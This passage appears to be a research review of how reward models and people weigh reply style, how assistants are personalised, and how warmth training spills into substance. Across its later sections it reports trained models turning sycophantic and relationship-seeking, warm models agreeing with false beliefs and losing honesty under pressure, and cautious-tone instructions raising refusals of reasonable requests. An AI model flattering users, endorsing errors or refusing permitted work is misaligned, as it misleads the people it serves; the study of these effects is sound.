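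$$\delta = \begin{cases} R(\text{Re}(y,1)) - R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)) & \text{if } y \text{ lacks the feature} \\ R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(\text{Re}(y,0)) & \text{if } y \text{ has it} \end{cases}$$

averaged over many replies. Unwanted changes, such as corrected spelling, should now appear on both sides and cancel.

To test this, Reber and colleagues needed a feature whose true effect they knew. They chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should make no difference to a reward model, and added typing errors only to reviews that started with one. One such review scored −7.6. A rewrite that began with a consonant scored −5.6, because the rewriting model had also corrected the typing. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points. When the model rewrote the review again to begin with a vowel, the score stayed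 at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. Over the whole dataset, the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero however many errors the researchers added, while the other estimates moved further from zero as errors were added.

For several leading reward models, comparing the scores of long and short replies in existing data suggested a much larger effect of length than RATE did. Some of the "length bias" that researchers attribute to reward models may therefore come from other differences between long and short replies. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice for RATE cost about $60.

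Rewriting twice works if unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions, and if their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the feature. Changes of tone could easily break the first condition. Suppose a model always drops the warning when it makes a reply gentler, but leaves warnings alone when it makes a reply blunter. If the original is blunt, the gentler rewrite loses the warning and the return to bluntness doesn't restore it, so the two rewrites differ only in tone. If the original is gentle, the blunt rewrite keeps the warning and the return to gentleness drops it. The researcher then compares a gentle reply without a warning to a blunt one with it, and blames the gentle tone for a drop in score caused by the missing warning. When the original is gentle, comparing it with the single blunt rewrite would have been safer.

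Reber and colleagues apply the method only to reward models, which can score thousands of rewrites. To find out what people like, researchers would have to show the rewrites to people, who can get bored when rating so many.

### Controlled pairs and human judges

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this with pairs of replies they made by rewriting twice. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 pairs for each. One reply in each pair had more of the feature. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority verdicts with those of four reward models and three general language models acting as judges.

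They report how often a model picked the reply with more of the feature, which they call skew, and how often its pick conflicted with the human majority, which they call miscalibration. The reward models picked the list in 89.5% of pairs and the longer reply in 60.1%. Across all five features, they conflicted with the majority in 39.4% of pairs. Conflicts were least frequent for lists, which people also liked, and exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness. Some of the conflict may come from the scoring, which counts a human tie as a vote against the reply with more of the feature.

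Skew alone can be misleading. The reward models picked sycophantic replies about as often as people did, but on different pairs, so they conflicted with the majority on 40.6% of the pairs. The general language models picked the sycophantic reply roughly 75–85% of the time, while people did so about half the time.

The training data was part of the cause. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data, annotators chose the reply with a list 65.5% of the time when only one reply had a list. The equivalent figure for jargon was 54.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the models on extra pairs in which the rejected reply had the unwanted feature. Average conflict with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but conflict rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The models learned from the extra pairs to treat lists as a fault, even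 though many people like them. For a personalised assistant, a general penalty on a matter of taste could be worse than the original bias.

These results show what reward models and people choose, but how far the results concern style depends on what the rewriting changed. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate each feature with a reply about the benefits of exercise. Here are the results of applying the working test for style to those illustrations.

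| Feature | What the rewrite did | Same substance? |
|---|---|---|
| **Lists** | Put the same three benefits into a numbered list | Yes |
| **Length** | Added 30 minutes a day, examples of exercise and an effect on a stress hormone, and weakened the claim with "may" | No |
| **Jargon** | Described blood pressure and weight in technical terms, and added a mechanism | Not for most readers |
| **Sycophancy** | Praised the question and exaggerated the benefits | No |
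| **Vagueness** | Left out inflammation and the risk of diabetes | No |

Only the list example passes. In the length example, the researchers describe their aim as adding redundant phrases, but the longer reply also gives advice about how much to exercise, and anyone who preferred that reply might have liked the advice. If many of the 100 pairs resemble this one, the preference for longer replies mixes a taste for length with a taste for detail, as it does in votes on Arena.

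### A crossed design for one prompt

The question about the ailing father shows how to avoid these problems. The four replies at the start of this report pair each tone with each piece of advice, but the gentle replies are 12 words longer than the blunt ones. The researcher can add two blunt replies as long as the gentle ones by opening them with "You asked whether to leave your job and care for your father." This 12-word sentence only restates the question, so it adds length without adding sympathy or new information.

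These six replies allow 15 pairs, of which eight are worth showing.

| Pair | What people's choices estimate |
|---|---|
| **Gentle family, long blunt family** | Liking for gentleness when the advice favours family |
| **Gentle career, long blunt career** | Liking for gentleness when the advice favours career |
| **Gentle family, gentle career** | Preference between the two kinds of advice in a gentle tone |
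| **Long blunt family, long blunt career** | The same preference in a blunt tone |
| **Gentle career, long blunt family** | How tone trades off against advice |
| **Gentle family, long blunt career** | Tone and advice combined, as in ordinary data |
| **Long blunt family, short blunt family** | Liking for length when the extra words add nothing |
| **Long blunt career, short blunt career** | The same liking, with the other advice |

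If the two tone pairs give different results, how much people prefer gentleness depends on the advice, which is the interaction described earlier. The mixed pairs test whether the simple model of scores holds. Suppose 70% of people prefer the gentle reply in both tone pairs, and 60% prefer family-first advice in both advice pairs. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts that 61% will choose the gentle career reply over the long blunt family one. If only 45% do, people may be using tone as a tie-breaker and ignoring it when the advice differs, or the group may contain some people who care about tone and others who care about advice. In either case, results from pairs that differ only in tone would exaggerate how much tone matters in ordinary use.

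With 200 judgments on each pair, or 1,600 in all, each share has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect that gap. Each person should see only one pair per prompt, since anyone who reads several versions of the same advice will soon work out what the researcher is varying. The replies should be randomly assigned to sides, and people should be able to choose "no preference". A few pairs with one off-topic answer will catch people who aren't reading. In the study by Huang and colleagues, voters passed 100 of 102 such checks.

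Before anyone votes, the researcher has to check the rewrites with the four-part test for changes of substance. A question specific to the prompt is also useful. If people who read "I'm so sorry to hear about your father" think his condition is more serious than those who read the blunt version, the sympathy has changed the message, and the researcher should either reword the sympathy or describe the father's condition in the prompt.

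Discarding the rewrites that fail the audit would leave only prompts for which tone and content are easy to separate, so the researcher should report how many fail and why. A preference for bluntness measured on questions about recipes and travel may not hold for questions about a diagnosis or a failing business, where a gentler version is more likely to lose some of the content.

Written reasons make the choices easier to interpret. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked participants to briefly justify each choice in four of their five studies, whereas the Compar:IA data contain no reasons that analysts can link to votes. In a pair meant to differ only in tone, a comment such as "this one was less sure that I should leave" reveals a flaw the audit missed. In the pair that sets tone against advice, reasons can show whether somebody chose the gentle career reply because it was kind or because they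 agreed with its advice. The person sorting the reasons shouldn't know which reply was chosen, or they may read the expected motive into a vague remark.

People don't always know why they chose a reply, and they may cite accuracy because it seems more respectable than enjoying a compliment. The researcher should therefore check the reasons people give against their choices. If people say they chose a reply for its advice but change their choice whenever the tone changes, their choices are the better evidence.

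### Where rewriting fails

Rewriting isolates a feature only if two replies can differ in that feature alone. Replies usually can't differ in hedging alone, because removing "probably" from "your knee will probably heal without surgery" also changes the claim. Rewriting twice doesn't cancel the change in the claim, because that change is part of what the researcher asked for.

A researcher can still study hedging by varying the facts along with the wording. The researcher could tell half the judges that 95% of such knees heal and the other half that 70% do, then show both groups the plain reply and the hedged one. Someone who would prefer the plain reply in either case likes confident wording, while someone who would prefer it only at 95% likes wording that matches the evidence. Without those figures, the two people look the same, and a developer who personalised an assistant on their choices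 might give both unwarranted certainty.

Other mixed dimensions can be split into a part that passes the audit and a part that doesn't. For bluntness, one comparison can add sympathy while keeping the verdict, and another can leave the verdict out. For refusals, one can add an apology while keeping the decision and the reason, and another can change the decision. A comparison measures style only if it keeps the verdict or decision. Register is harder to split, because plain language for a child must omit some of the detail a legal letter needs.

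Adding hedges to the features in style control doesn't solve the problem. If voters dislike hedges, the adjustment raises the score of every model that hedges, whether or not the hedges are justified. A model that hedges every arithmetic answer would gain as much as one that hedges only the answers that might be wrong.

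## Learning one person's preferences from few ratings

A rewriting experiment can measure how much a group of people likes gentleness, but a personalised assistant has to learn what one user likes, usually from far fewer choices. Suppose a user picks the gentler of two replies 60% of the time. To tell this tendency from a coin flip, a developer can use the standard formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page of a US government handbook on statistics. With the usual error rates, the formula becomes:

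$$N \ge \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.842\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

Here $p$ is how often the user picks the gentler reply. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of seeing a tendency that isn't there, and the 0.842 to a 20% chance of missing a real one. For $p = 0.6$, the formula gives 194 comparisons, and stronger tendencies need fewer.

| How often the user picks the gentler reply | 55% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
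|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Comparisons needed** | 783 | 194 | 47 | 20 | 10 |

Participants in PRISM held a median of six conversations, which is enough to reveal only a person's strong tastes. The figures in the table also apply only if the two replies always differ in gentleness and in nothing else the user cares about. If only one pair in ten differs in gentleness, a user with a 60% tendency has to judge about 1,940 pairs before the tendency can be detected.

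### Borrowing from other people

Personalisation methods get around this shortage by learning from everyone which tastes people tend to have, then working out where each user fits. The personal codes that Kirk and colleagues used in PRISM-X are an example. Each is a user embedding, a set of numbers that represents a person, and the software builds it as a mixture:

$$e_i = \sum_k w_{ik} V_k$$

All users share the components $V_k$, which the model learns from all the participants' choices. Only the weights $w_{ik}$ are specific to user $i$. Each choice also helps train a generic code, which the model uses for people it has no data on.

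Reward factorisation applies the same idea to scores. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, use the same formula as Kang, $r_i = \lambda_i^\top \phi$, in which each user has their own weights $\lambda_i$ on a shared set of base scores $\phi$. Once the base scores are fixed, fitting a new user takes only an ordinary logistic regression. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) reports that a few dozen ranked pairs are enough. Shenfeld and colleagues need only 10 to 20 because they always ask about the pair whose answer is most uncertain, and 15 such questions did as well as more than 40 random ones. These figures are lower than 194 because the methods only need weights that predict better than the average person's, and don't have to establish that a user has any particular taste.

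The base scores may not match anything a developer would recognise. For any invertible matrix $R$,

$$\lambda_i^\top \phi = (\lambda_i^\top R^{-1})(R\,\phi)$$

so the weights and the base scores can change together without changing a single prediction. In the earlier example, a user scored replies as $aG + bF$, where $G$ was gentleness and $F$ was family-first advice. A learner might instead settle on the base scores $G + F$ and $G - F$, with weights $(a+b)/2$ and $(a-b)/2$. The totals are identical for every user and every reply, but neither weight is about tone alone. A developer who turned down the first one to make the assistant blunter would also make it favour careers. Having varied users doesn't help, because Kang's condition exposes only errors that would change somebody's best reply. To get a weight on tone alone, the developer has to decide in advance which feature counts as tone.

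The number of comparisons each person makes can also put a hard limit on what can be learned. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (2024) studies a model in which each person has an ideal item in a space of $d$ dimensions and prefers items closer to it. Everyone measures distance in the same way. If each person makes $d$ or fewer comparisons, and the items have no special structure, the data fit every possible measure of distance equally well. Recruiting more people doesn't help, because each new person adds another unknown ideal item.

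Shenfeld and colleagues also need many people to judge the same pair of replies, but PRISM's participants rarely did so because they wrote their own prompts. The researchers therefore used language models to simulate the participants, collecting 50 judgments for each prompt. With ten answers from each simulated user, personalised replies beat ordinary ones 80% of the time.

Twenty-eight volunteers also tried the method, each making 15 choices to train it and 15 to test it. They preferred the personalised replies to GPT-4o's usual ones 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). Much of what the method learned was probably style, because the base scores came from simulated users with traits such as a liking for short or long replies, and GPT-4 gave those scores labels like "Informal vs. Formal". The test did not include a version of GPT-4o tuned to the volunteers' average taste,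 which they might have preferred to the usual GPT-4o nearly as often.

In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025), a language model turns a person's example ratings into a short written description of their values, which a user can read, unlike a code or a list of weights. These descriptions kept at least 70% of the information in the examples that helped predict the person's other ratings, and they predicted those ratings better than demographic facts did.

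### What people say they want and what they reward

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used PRISM to compare what people say they want with what they reward. Their sample covers 1,396 participants and 29,347 opening replies. Before the conversations, each participant rated how much seven qualities of an AI model mattered to them, on a scale from 0 to 100. The qualities included factual accuracy, safety, creativity and whether replies reflect the participant's values.

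The researchers first estimated which features of a reply were associated with higher ratings. They compared only replies that the same person had rated for the same prompt, and controlled for which model wrote each reply and where it appeared on the screen. The table shows the estimated change in rating, out of 100, for a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature.

| Feature | Change in rating |
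|---|---|
| **Length** | +5.6 |
| **Similarity to the prompt's subject** | +3.7 |
| **Lists and headings** | +1.9 |
| **Coherence** | +1.6 |
| **Words of caution** | +0.1 (not significant) |
| **Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers** | −2.1 |

Length had the largest weight, although the survey included no question about it and PRISM's researchers had tried to keep all the replies short. Length mattered more when the prompt was long or the topic was controversial.

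Chen and colleagues then checked whether people who called a quality important gave it more weight in their ratings. They measured each quality from the text, for example by counting numbers and capitalised words for factual accuracy and cautionary phrases for safety. On average, people who rated a quality one standard deviation more important gave its text measure only 0.09 points more weight, which is indistinguishable from zero.

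The result changed when the researchers replaced the text measures with other participants' opinions of the models. People who said they wanted factual replies gave higher ratings to models that others found factual, and the same held for the other qualities. The average effect was 0.93 points, and it vanished when the researchers paired each priority with the wrong quality. So the first result probably reflects poor measures more than people's ignorance of their own tastes. The count of numbers and names in a reply had almost no relation to how factual people found it, whereas longer replies seemed more factual to them. Opinions averaged over many people are also less noisy than a word count.

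Values are an exception. In the version of the analysis that included all the measures together, the effect was 1.50 for helpfulness and 1.43 for fluency, but only 0.17 (standard error 0.29) for the item about reflecting "my values or cultural perspectives". This makes sense, because a model that reflects other people's values may not reflect yours. A developer can use other users' opinions to find out which model is fluent, but not which one suits a particular user's view of family and work.

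Participants' reasons for choosing a reply were also much more strongly associated with their own impression of it (a standardised association of 0.55) than with its length (0.03). Reasons may therefore show how a reply came across without showing what produced that impression.

Concrete statements were the most useful. In comments after their conversations, 7% of participants asked at least once for shorter replies and 24% for longer ones. Those who had asked for shorter replies in other conversations gave length less weight. Asking for shorter replies in all their other conversations would lower that weight by an estimated 6 points, enough to cancel the average preference for length. Requests from earlier conversations alone also predicted later ratings. How people ranked the seven abstract qualities added no detectable information about length. The size of the effect is uncertain because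 the rules used to find these requests identified only about a fifth of those an independent coder found.

### How much personal information helps

Information about a person helps an assistant only if it improves predictions of what they will like next. Chen and colleagues began with a pooled model, which gives everyone the same weights. It correctly ordered 65.8% of pairs from new conversations. They then added different kinds of personal information.

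| Change to the pooled model | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| **Add comments about length and formatting from the person's other conversations** | +0.13 |
| **Add the person's liking for particular models** | +0.13 (not significant) |
| **Add personal weights on features such as length** | −0.02 (not significant) |
| **Add stated priorities, in four different ways** | −0.23 to +0.02 (none a significant gain) |
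| **Add demographics and experience with AI** | −0.55 |
| **Use a more flexible pooled model, with no personal information** | +1.11 |

The flexible model learned from pairs of replies and could adjust the weight on one feature according to the others. The model's improvement was more than eight times the best gain from personal information. The 0.13-point gain from comments might be due to chance, since the researchers didn't correct its confidence interval for the number of things they tried.

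People seemed to differ in how much they preferred longer replies. On a scale that adjusts for how widely each person spread their ratings, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation between people of 0.17. If those weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter replies. Each person's weight also varied between conversations about as much as weights varied between people.

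To test whether they could measure an individual's taste, the researchers split each participant's conversations into random halves and estimated the weights separately for each half. The correlation between the two estimates averaged 0.02. They then simulated people whose tastes differed by the estimated amount, and the correlation for length was only 0.04. Doubling the differences raised it to 0.13. With six conversations per person, people's tastes would therefore look almost random even if they were stable.

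The evidence for those stable tastes depends on the statistical model. A simpler method with fewer assumptions estimated how much people differ in the weight they give to length, but its range was so wide that it included zero.

### PRISM-X

The 530 people who returned for PRISM-X came from 52 countries. Each talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which: an ordinary Llama model, a version trained on everyone's PRISM choices, a version that also used personal codes, and a model prompted with facts about the participant. They had four of these conversations, one each about a topic of their choice, their values, a controversy and their emotional wellbeing.

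| Model | Share choosing its opening reply | Rating after the conversation, compared with the ordinary model | Average opening reply, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Personal codes** | 31.8% | +5.8 | 355 |
| **Pooled training** | 28.5% | +4.3 | 355 |
| **Ordinary** | 22.0% | 0 | 306 |
| **Personal prompt** | 17.7% | −3.6 | 262 |

The pooled model achieved about three-quarters of the gain in ratings without information about which participant it was talking to. The personal codes added only about 1.5 points out of 100, and participants' rankings of the two versions after talking to them did not differ significantly. Participants would pay about 43 cents a week more for the version with personal codes than for the ordinary model, and 33 cents more for the pooled one, though no money changed hands.

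Pooled training may itself have provided some personalisation. People's questions reflect something about them, so a model can learn which replies suit each kind of question. If returning participants raised the same kinds of topics as before, the pooled model would already have learned what they liked.

Length explains part of both gains. Each extra 100 characters in an opening reply multiplied the odds of people choosing it by 1.57, so the trained models' extra 49 characters should have raised the odds by about 25%. The odds actually rose by 31% over the ordinary model with pooled training and by 46% with personal codes. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the version with personal codes still did significantly better than the ordinary model, while the pooled version's advantage shrank more. The two trained versions' opening replies were equally long on average, so length can't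 explain the gap between them.

Training also changed traits other than length. GPT-5.4 scored all the models' replies from 1 to 10 on several traits. The two trained versions scored 0.50 higher for sycophancy, 0.46 higher for specificity and 0.63 higher for relationship-seeking, which means acting like a friend and claiming shared experiences. They scored slightly lower for willingness to take a position. With length held constant, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.3 points higher, each point of relationship-seeking with 1.1, and each point of specificity with 4.9. The trained models had evidently learned from the ratings that people liked agreement as well as useful detail.

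Sycophancy also built up within conversations. A sycophantic reply tended to be followed by a more sycophantic message from the user, and vice versa. Participants had to spend only two minutes on each set of four conversations, so their ratings are no evidence of whether they would be glad to have such an assistant after six months.

Afterwards, participants rated six ways of personalising an assistant for usefulness, comfort and how much control they would keep. The table shows the average of the three ratings, out of 100.

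| Source of information about the user | Average rating |
|---|---|
| **Instructions the user writes** | 76 |
| **The user's ratings of replies** | 73 |
| **Full chat history** | 64 |
| **Demographics** | 61 |
| **Personality, mood or mental health** | 50 |
| **Facial expressions or eye movements** | 36 |

People clearly preferred being asked what they wanted over being profiled. Their stated wishes also seemed fairly durable. When the researchers showed people their own instructions for an AI model, written two years earlier, 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences. Seeing your own words probably encourages you to agree with them. When invited to make changes, 47% did, though most edits were small.

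Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. Given the transcripts of a person's conversations, it picked that person's favourite model 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. In aggregate, though, the simulated rankings came close to the real order of the four models. Simulated users may therefore be adequate for choosing one model for the public. But Shenfeld and colleagues' 80% win rate also came from simulated users, so it is weak evidence that their method can fit a real person.

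### When people contradict themselves

All these methods assume that each person has preferences to learn, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often don't. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They searched PRISM for pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same person had rated. In 20% of the 683 pairs they found, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One participant gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

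The researchers examined 44 of these contradictions in which the prompt, reply and model were identical. They classed 57% as non-attitudes, where the person had no real opinion but had to give a score. Another 32% were constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. These percentages describe only contradictions, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

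Some of these cases may have a less worrying explanation. PRISM participants rated several replies side by side, so they might give the same plain greeting 100 next to a garbled reply and 10 next to a charming one. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing replies only within a conversation.

The inconsistency is harder to dismiss in the second dataset, PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, 17% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

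Removing the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests, because those raters tended to see less harm. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased and doesn't average out. However, part of this pattern may come from the scale, because someone who scores everything above 90 can't give two scores 15 points apart.

Users' inconsistency limits how well any method can predict their choices. A user who picks the gentler reply 80% of the time will contradict themselves on 32% of repeated comparisons, and even a perfect model of their taste will predict only 80% of their choices. In simulations by Saravanan and colleagues, repeated comparisons without a "no preference" option couldn't distinguish people who choose erratically from people who have no preference.

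### Do people differ little, or are the differences hard to recover?

The small gains from personalisation have two possible explanations. People may want much the same things from an assistant, so a pooled model already suits nearly everyone. Or they may differ in ways that these data and methods capture poorly.

The success of pooled training in PRISM-X supports the first explanation. So does the earlier attempt to personalise a reward model on Community Alignment, which gained almost nothing although the typical user in the sample had supplied 225 comparisons. Detecting a 60% tendency takes 194 comparisons if the feature differs in every pair, but most features differ less often. For instance, the replies differed in their emphasis on sustainability in only 13% of Community Alignment's pairs. A typical user would have seen that difference about 29 times, which is just enough to detect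 a 75% tendency. Even this overestimates what can be detected, because a choice among four replies produces three comparisons that aren't independent.

For length, the second explanation is more convincing. Chen and colleagues found differences between people that were large compared with the average, and their simulations show why six conversations couldn't recover them. People's requests for shorter or longer replies also predicted their later ratings, which would be strange if everyone had the same taste. The personal codes in PRISM-X helped a little, even though they were two years old and based on a handful of conversations. Still, most people liked longer replies to some degree, so a developer who personalises length should expect to help a minority a lot and everyone else slightly.

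These results can't settle the question for values. PRISM's replies seldom took different sides, so a pooled model could predict the preferences of people with opposed moral views equally well. Personal information would then appear useless whether those people wanted different advice or the same advice.

### Inferring values

Nearly every pair of replies differs in length, so even a short history contains some evidence of whether a user prefers longer replies, but a value may come up only once in six conversations, or never. Suppose half of all users put family first and choose family-first advice 60% of the time, while the other half choose it 40% of the time. After a user has chosen it once, the chance that they put family first is only 60%. An assistant that acted on that choice would be wrong about two in five of these users. It would be wrong more often if the family-first reply was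 also the longer one, because some users may have chosen it for its length.

When a user has given only a few ratings, methods that draw on other people's ratings usually assume that the user's preferences are close to the average. A user who prefers short replies then gets one that is somewhat too long, and can ask for a shorter one. If the method makes the same assumption about values, the user gets advice based on how most people rank family and career, presented as if the assistant had fitted it to them.

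Asking the user is better, provided that the question is specific. Chen and colleagues learned little about length from abstract priorities, and the questionnaire about values described earlier barely predicted which value people would put first in a given situation. So before advising the user with the ailing father, an assistant could ask how much the job matters to them compared with giving the care themselves. One honest answer would be more useful than dozens of choices between replies. But a user who hasn't made up their mind may form a preference on the spot, and the wording of the question could influence it. The assistant should therefore use the answer for this decision, and check again before applying it to another.

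## What else changes when manner is personalised

Even if a developer is right that a user likes a warm manner, making the assistant warmer may change what it tells the user. This is spillover, a change in the substance of a model's replies caused by training or instructing it to change its manner. A user who wanted kinder wording could end up with an assistant that doesn't point out their mistakes.

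### How one trait carries another

Language models learn from text in which some traits tend to appear together. Suppose half the speakers in that text are friends and half are examiners.

| Speaker | How often they sound warm | How often they correct a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| **Friends** | 80% | 50% |
| **Examiners** | 10% | 95% |

Across all the text, friends correct 50% of mistakes and other speakers correct 95%, for an overall rate of 72.5%. Because friends account for 89% of the warm passages, warm speakers correct only about 55% (0.89 × 50% + 0.11 × 95%). A model trained on warm replies may come to write more like a friend in general. It would then be less likely to correct a user who claims that coughing hard will stop a heart attack, even if every reply in its training data kept its corrections.

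Traits seem to come in bundles inside models. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded their activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles. In Qwen 3 32B, one direction seems to run from caregivers and counsellors to hackers and spies, so pushing that model away from bluntness might change many of its other traits. The researchers could examine only one of the models before its assistant training, and its directions were almost the same then, which suggests that it learned the bundles from ordinary text.

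*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies this idea to warmth. If $\theta$ is the angle between a model's direction for warmth and its direction for complying with harmful requests, then moving the model a distance $d$ towards warmth also moves it $d\cos\theta$ towards compliance. The two directions overlapped heavily in Llama 3.1 8B but only slightly in Mistral and Qwen models, so the same training could have different side effects in different models. Training also reduced the overlap in all four models tested, so measuring it beforehand is an imperfect guide to those side effects.

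Preference data can link traits too. If the warmer of two replies is usually also the more agreeable one, a model that learns from people's choices will pick up both traits. This may partly explain why sycophancy rose in PRISM-X.

### Training models to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested five models from 2024: two sizes of Llama 3.1, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies from 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style with the same content. They then trained each model on the rewritten replies and compared it with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

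The warm models made more errors on all four question sets, from 4.9 percentage points more for general knowledge to 8.6 more for medicine. The researchers also added sentences to the questions, such as an expression of sadness or a wrong guess ("I think the answer is London").

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| **The question alone** | 7.4 |
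| **Admiration or deference towards the model** | 5.2 |
| **Sadness** | 11.9 |
| **A false belief** | 11.0 |
| **A false belief and an emotion** | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but 7.4 points is the better figure for ordinary questions. The larger gaps appeared when users were sad or mistaken, which is when a correction is hardest to give and often most useful. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the research (2026) describes a warm model that called coughing "an interesting response" to a heart attack. Most models would have rejected the idea.

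Several checks suggest that warmth caused the extra errors. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the gap in error rates only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. They refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and, apart from the smallest Llama, did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. For three of the larger models, the researchers repeated the training with replies rewritten to be cold (direct, concise and unemotional). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Telling the original models to be warm, without any training, also increased errors, but the increase was smaller and less consistent.

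One weakness of the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) is how the training replies were rewritten. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to preserve every factual detail, but also to reassure users and validate their feelings. Reassurance easily becomes endorsement, and they checked only 50 of the rewritten messages. Some of the warm models' agreeableness may therefore have come directly from the training replies.

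Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, challenged the conclusion that warmth caused these declines. They gathered about ten times as many conversations from the same source and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on them, once with warm replies and once with the replies unchanged. These are the average changes in score across the three models.

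| Test | Training on unchanged replies | Training on warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| **Common misconceptions** | −7.0 points | −5.7 points |
| **General knowledge** | −7.0 points | −6.7 points |
| **Medicine** | −5.0 points | −5.3 points |

Training on the unchanged replies did about as much damage as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the damage to the data, which were long chats with ChatGPT and so very different from single factual questions.

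They then trained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, and warm training barely changed these three scores. But on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as true, warm training lowered honesty from 50% to 27% for Llama, from 31% to 22% for Qwen and from 68% to 55% for DeepSeek. Another version of the training matched the tone to the subject, using a direct tone for mathematics, a firm one for mistaken users and a warm one for emotional support. It produced higher honesty than warm training in all three models. Part of that advantage may come from the firm examples, which gave the models practice in disagreeing. The experiment also had no version with an unchanged tone, so it can't show how much of the fall in honesty was due to warmth.

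The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Shi and colleagues show that small models can lose accuracy from this kind of training whatever its tone. Cold training did little harm to the larger models Ibrahim and colleagues tested, so that probably doesn't explain their results. The rebuttal is a good reason to include a control with an unchanged tone, but it doesn't show that warmth is harmless, least of all when a user is wrong.

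### Short, formal and friendly instructions

Most style personalisation relies on instructions, which can also remove content. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) gave two older models 40 requests for explanations or advice, with and without an instruction about style. GPT-4o compared each pair of replies and rated how thoroughly they covered the topic.

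| Instruction | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| **Use a professional tone** | −13% | −20% |
| **Leave out openers such as "Certainly!"** | −18% | −40% |
| **Use hedging language** | −26% | −27% |

None of these instructions asked for less information, but without its usual opener, Qwen's average reply shrank from 448 words to 113. The researchers think training had linked full answers to a few familiar openings. Larger models did no better under bans on commas or common words, but the researchers tested the instructions about tone only on these two small models.

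In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5-mini and two smaller models to reply in styles described by 12 adjectives, such as "concise", "friendly" and "polite". Another model judged whether each reply showed more of a given quality than a neutral reply did. Concise replies seemed more expert than neutral ones only 26% of the time, and more helpful 23% of the time. When Llama 3 was asked to be both concise and expert, rather than only concise, its replies seemed more expert 71% of the time, up from 28%, but more concise only 48% of the time, down from 81%. These figures measure impressions, and a short answer can be correct without sounding expert, but they suggest that adding a second adjective may undo the effect of the first.

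The same instruction can affect models quite differently. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), the same request for brevity shortened large models' replies by 60% and small models' by 15%. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm with everyone, its general knowledge score fell from 73% to 62%. The warm instruction halved Llama 3.1 8B's medical reasoning score but raised its mathematics score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because a long prompt led it to work through the steps. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) found that agreeable personas were more sycophantic in some models, while in others the relationship was absent or reversed.

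GPT-4o-mini did better when its warmth was limited to emotional messages, keeping its accuracy in general knowledge and nearly all of its accuracy in mathematics. Personalising manner can also change how often models refuse. The instruction to sound cautious, described earlier, led them to refuse reasonable requests far more often.

### Training on values

Changing a model's values can also change its manner. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, trained eight open models on 15 "values", one at a time. These included fairness and privacy, but also traits such as humour, which would usually count as style in this report. For each value, they searched existing preference data for pairs in which only one reply expressed it, and trained the model to prefer that reply.

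Whichever value they were trained on, the models became more empathetic in tone and more inclined to validate the user. Training on honesty, legality or privacy made them refuse harmful requests more often. Training on creativity reduced these refusals more than training on deception or violence did. Scores on knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed these changes.

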